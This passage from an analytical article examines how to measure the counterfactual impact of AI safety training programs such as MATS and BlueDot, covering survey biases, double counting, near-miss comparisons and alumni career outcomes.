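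The grantmaker who published the results conceded several biases. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do field-building themselves. Respondents may also have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. The answers mostly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, and the grantmaker warned against treating them as current. The team tried to correct for some of these problems when it used the data but did not publish an adjusted figure.

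The survey was also biased in who could take part. It sought people who were already doing useful work or seemed likely to, so it mostly left out those who had attended a program and then given up or gone into capabilities research. It can therefore show that successful people often credit field-building, but not how often field-building produces successful people.

Even when participants answer honestly, it is hard to credit one program for their careers. Max Nadeau, who now works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, met people working on AI safety at Harvard, and through them the organizers of a retreat in California. Someone he met at the retreat offered him a place as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had expected to be in the area for three days but stayed for six weeks. The bootcamp led to an internship at Redwood,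 where he met the person who later offered him a job. Asked what had mattered most, he named the retreat and the Harvard community. Harvard, the retreat and Redwood could each reasonably count him as a success, so a combined total would count him three times.

### Why a job is not a counterfactual effect

Suppose that 100 people complete a program and 80 of them later work in AI safety. If 50 of the 100 would have worked in AI safety anyway, the program added 30 people:

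80 − 50 = 30

If 80 of a program's 100 participants go on to work in the field, it can advertise a rate of 80%, but it added only five people if 75 of them would have entered the field anyway. Nobody can directly observe how many would have done so. The number is probably high for selective programs, because they choose people who are able and already committed. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have attended without any stipend, and people that determined might well have found another way into the field.

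BlueDot, unusually, tried to estimate how many people would not have been working in AI safety without its course. Excluding 18 who already worked in the field, it counted 105 people newly working in AI safety. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot compared these 20 people's plans with what they did, read their survey answers, and judged that most of them would not have been working in AI safety without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20.

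Twenty people are about 6% of the 342 students and one-sixth of the headline figure. The course could still have been excellent value at roughly £7,500 for each person added, based on a total cost of £150,000, or about £440 per student. The true number added could be higher than 20, because some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without the course. It could also be lower, because some of the 20 might have become interested anyway as AI became much more prominent between 2022 and 2024.

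Programs can also help by getting people into the field sooner. If the 50 people in the example who would have worked in safety anyway each start a year earlier, the field gains 50 years of work. BlueDot credits its course with speeding up the 85, and Kidd has described speed as MATS's main goal. A count of jobs taken a year or two later leaves out this benefit, which matters most to people who expect very powerful AI soon.

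A job count may also not show a change in what somebody does within the field. Marius Hobbhahn had studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work and had a grant for it before attending MATS in early 2023. In the example, Hobbhahn would be one of the 50. But Hobbhahn credits MATS with the time to develop an agenda and the chance to find Apollo Research's first team, and believes Apollo would not exist without it. Timaeus, another organization that MATS alumni started, is a less clear case. Its entry in the 2024 survey gives a guess that something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

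A program's count may overstate how many people it added to the field. If 20 of the 30 people counted took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the field may have gained only ten. In the 2025 survey, 32 people told MATS that they had gained better research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger resume, and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. Better skills can add to the research that gets done, while a better resume may only change who gets the job, though it can save the employer time in choosing.

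### Comparing participants with near misses

A better estimate would compare participants with similar people who did not attend. Asking alumni what they would have done otherwise is a poor substitute, because they can only guess. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that MATS has asked this question. MATS also asked alumni about their publications in 2024, and 78 percent said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Combining those two answers hides how many alumni were fairly sure, and those who are grateful to the program may overstate its effect.

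The most practical comparison is between applicants who were narrowly accepted and those who narrowly missed selection. An evaluator would use the scores from one application round to identify people just above and just below the cutoff, then look them up about 18 months later. If 60% of those just above worked in AI safety and 45% of those just below did, the program's estimated effect on people near the cutoff would be 15 percentage points. Economists have used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study research grants and startup accelerators.

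The method works only if people on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike, and MATS's records suggest that they often are. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of scholars, depending on the cohort. Scores on a programming test helped predict who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings.

MATS may also have a suitable group, since in the summer of 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Groups of that size would give only a rough estimate. If 60% of those offered a place and 45% of those on the waiting list went into AI safety, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 30 points. Comparing only people very near the cutoff would widen the margin, so programs would probably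 have to pool their data.

An evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety proposed this design in 2026 after auditing 17 training programs, including MATS and BlueDot. None of the 17 had published any comparison group, and only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their results. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's effects in detail several times but has never published the results. ML4Good, which runs short courses, said in response to the audit that it would aim to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort.

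Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by a program or its funder, but thought it would require expertise in AI safety strategy that was hard to hire. Kidd was more skeptical of a suggestion to choose some participants by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own scholars, and because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up applicants MATS has already rejected.

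Comparing participants with near misses can't show what a program does for its strongest participants, who may produce much of its value but were the most likely to succeed without it. Rejected applicants can also attend another program. If they all found an equally good one, the comparison would show no effect for any single program, even if the programs together had a large one. Kidd has argued that MATS should be compared with a world without it or anything like it, where junior researchers apply for money, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Tracking near misses would not show what happens in that world.

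### What the records say about the complaints

The job records are evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, that most people trained around 2022 had nowhere to go. BlueDot found 105 new people in the field about two years after a single round of its course, even though FTX collapsed in between. About half of the early MATS alumni who responded had a job or internship in alignment by 2024.

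The 78% that MATS reports includes the 29% who were working independently, which often means having a grant rather than a job. Thirty-nine percent of respondents said job recommendations would help them. One respondent had been applying for years to any AI safety position that fit their constraints and found short-term grants too stressful to go back to.

Measuring the shortage requires knowing how many people wanted a safety job and could not get one. BlueDot did not publish how many of the 219 people it did not find in the field had wanted to work in it. Records of people who got into a program cannot confirm or refute Hobbhahn's guess about how many capable people the field was missing. The best figures also cover people who trained by 2023, before competition for places and jobs became as severe as it is now.

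All the figures on spillover show many more people in safety than in capabilities, unless safety jobs at AI companies count as capabilities work. Even so, a ratio of 8 to 1 between safety and capabilities is worse than MATS expected in 2023, when it thought even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort very unlikely. At that ratio, a cohort in which 54 people had jobs in safety or capabilities would include six capabilities researchers. MATS may have meant only people who would not have done capabilities research otherwise, and the ratio doesn't show how many of the six fit that description. For the same reason, it can't be used directly in the formula for a program's net effect. The figures also come mostly from MATS, while the complaint applied most strongly to MLAB.

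Kidd claimed that mentors' ratings of participants and programming-test scores had consistently improved. MATS's 2026 analysis found no clear improvement in the ratings, which averaged 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four main cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, though Kidd may have been thinking of a longer period. The ratings don't show a decline either, but mentors' standards could have changed as the field grew. The test scores are weaker evidence of quality than Kidd suggested, since they did not predict mentors' ratings, although this may be partly because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted.

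Career records give very little information about the range of participants' ideas. A researcher who has adopted a mentor's whole view of the problem and one who has rejected it can work at the same organization, and both count as working in AI safety. Publication counts are also limited in this way. Of the alumni who answered in 2024, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, but the figure doesn't show whether any of it departed from established agendas. Refine's score of 0 out of 5, by contrast, measured originality, and four of its five participants would have counted as successes in most of these surveys.
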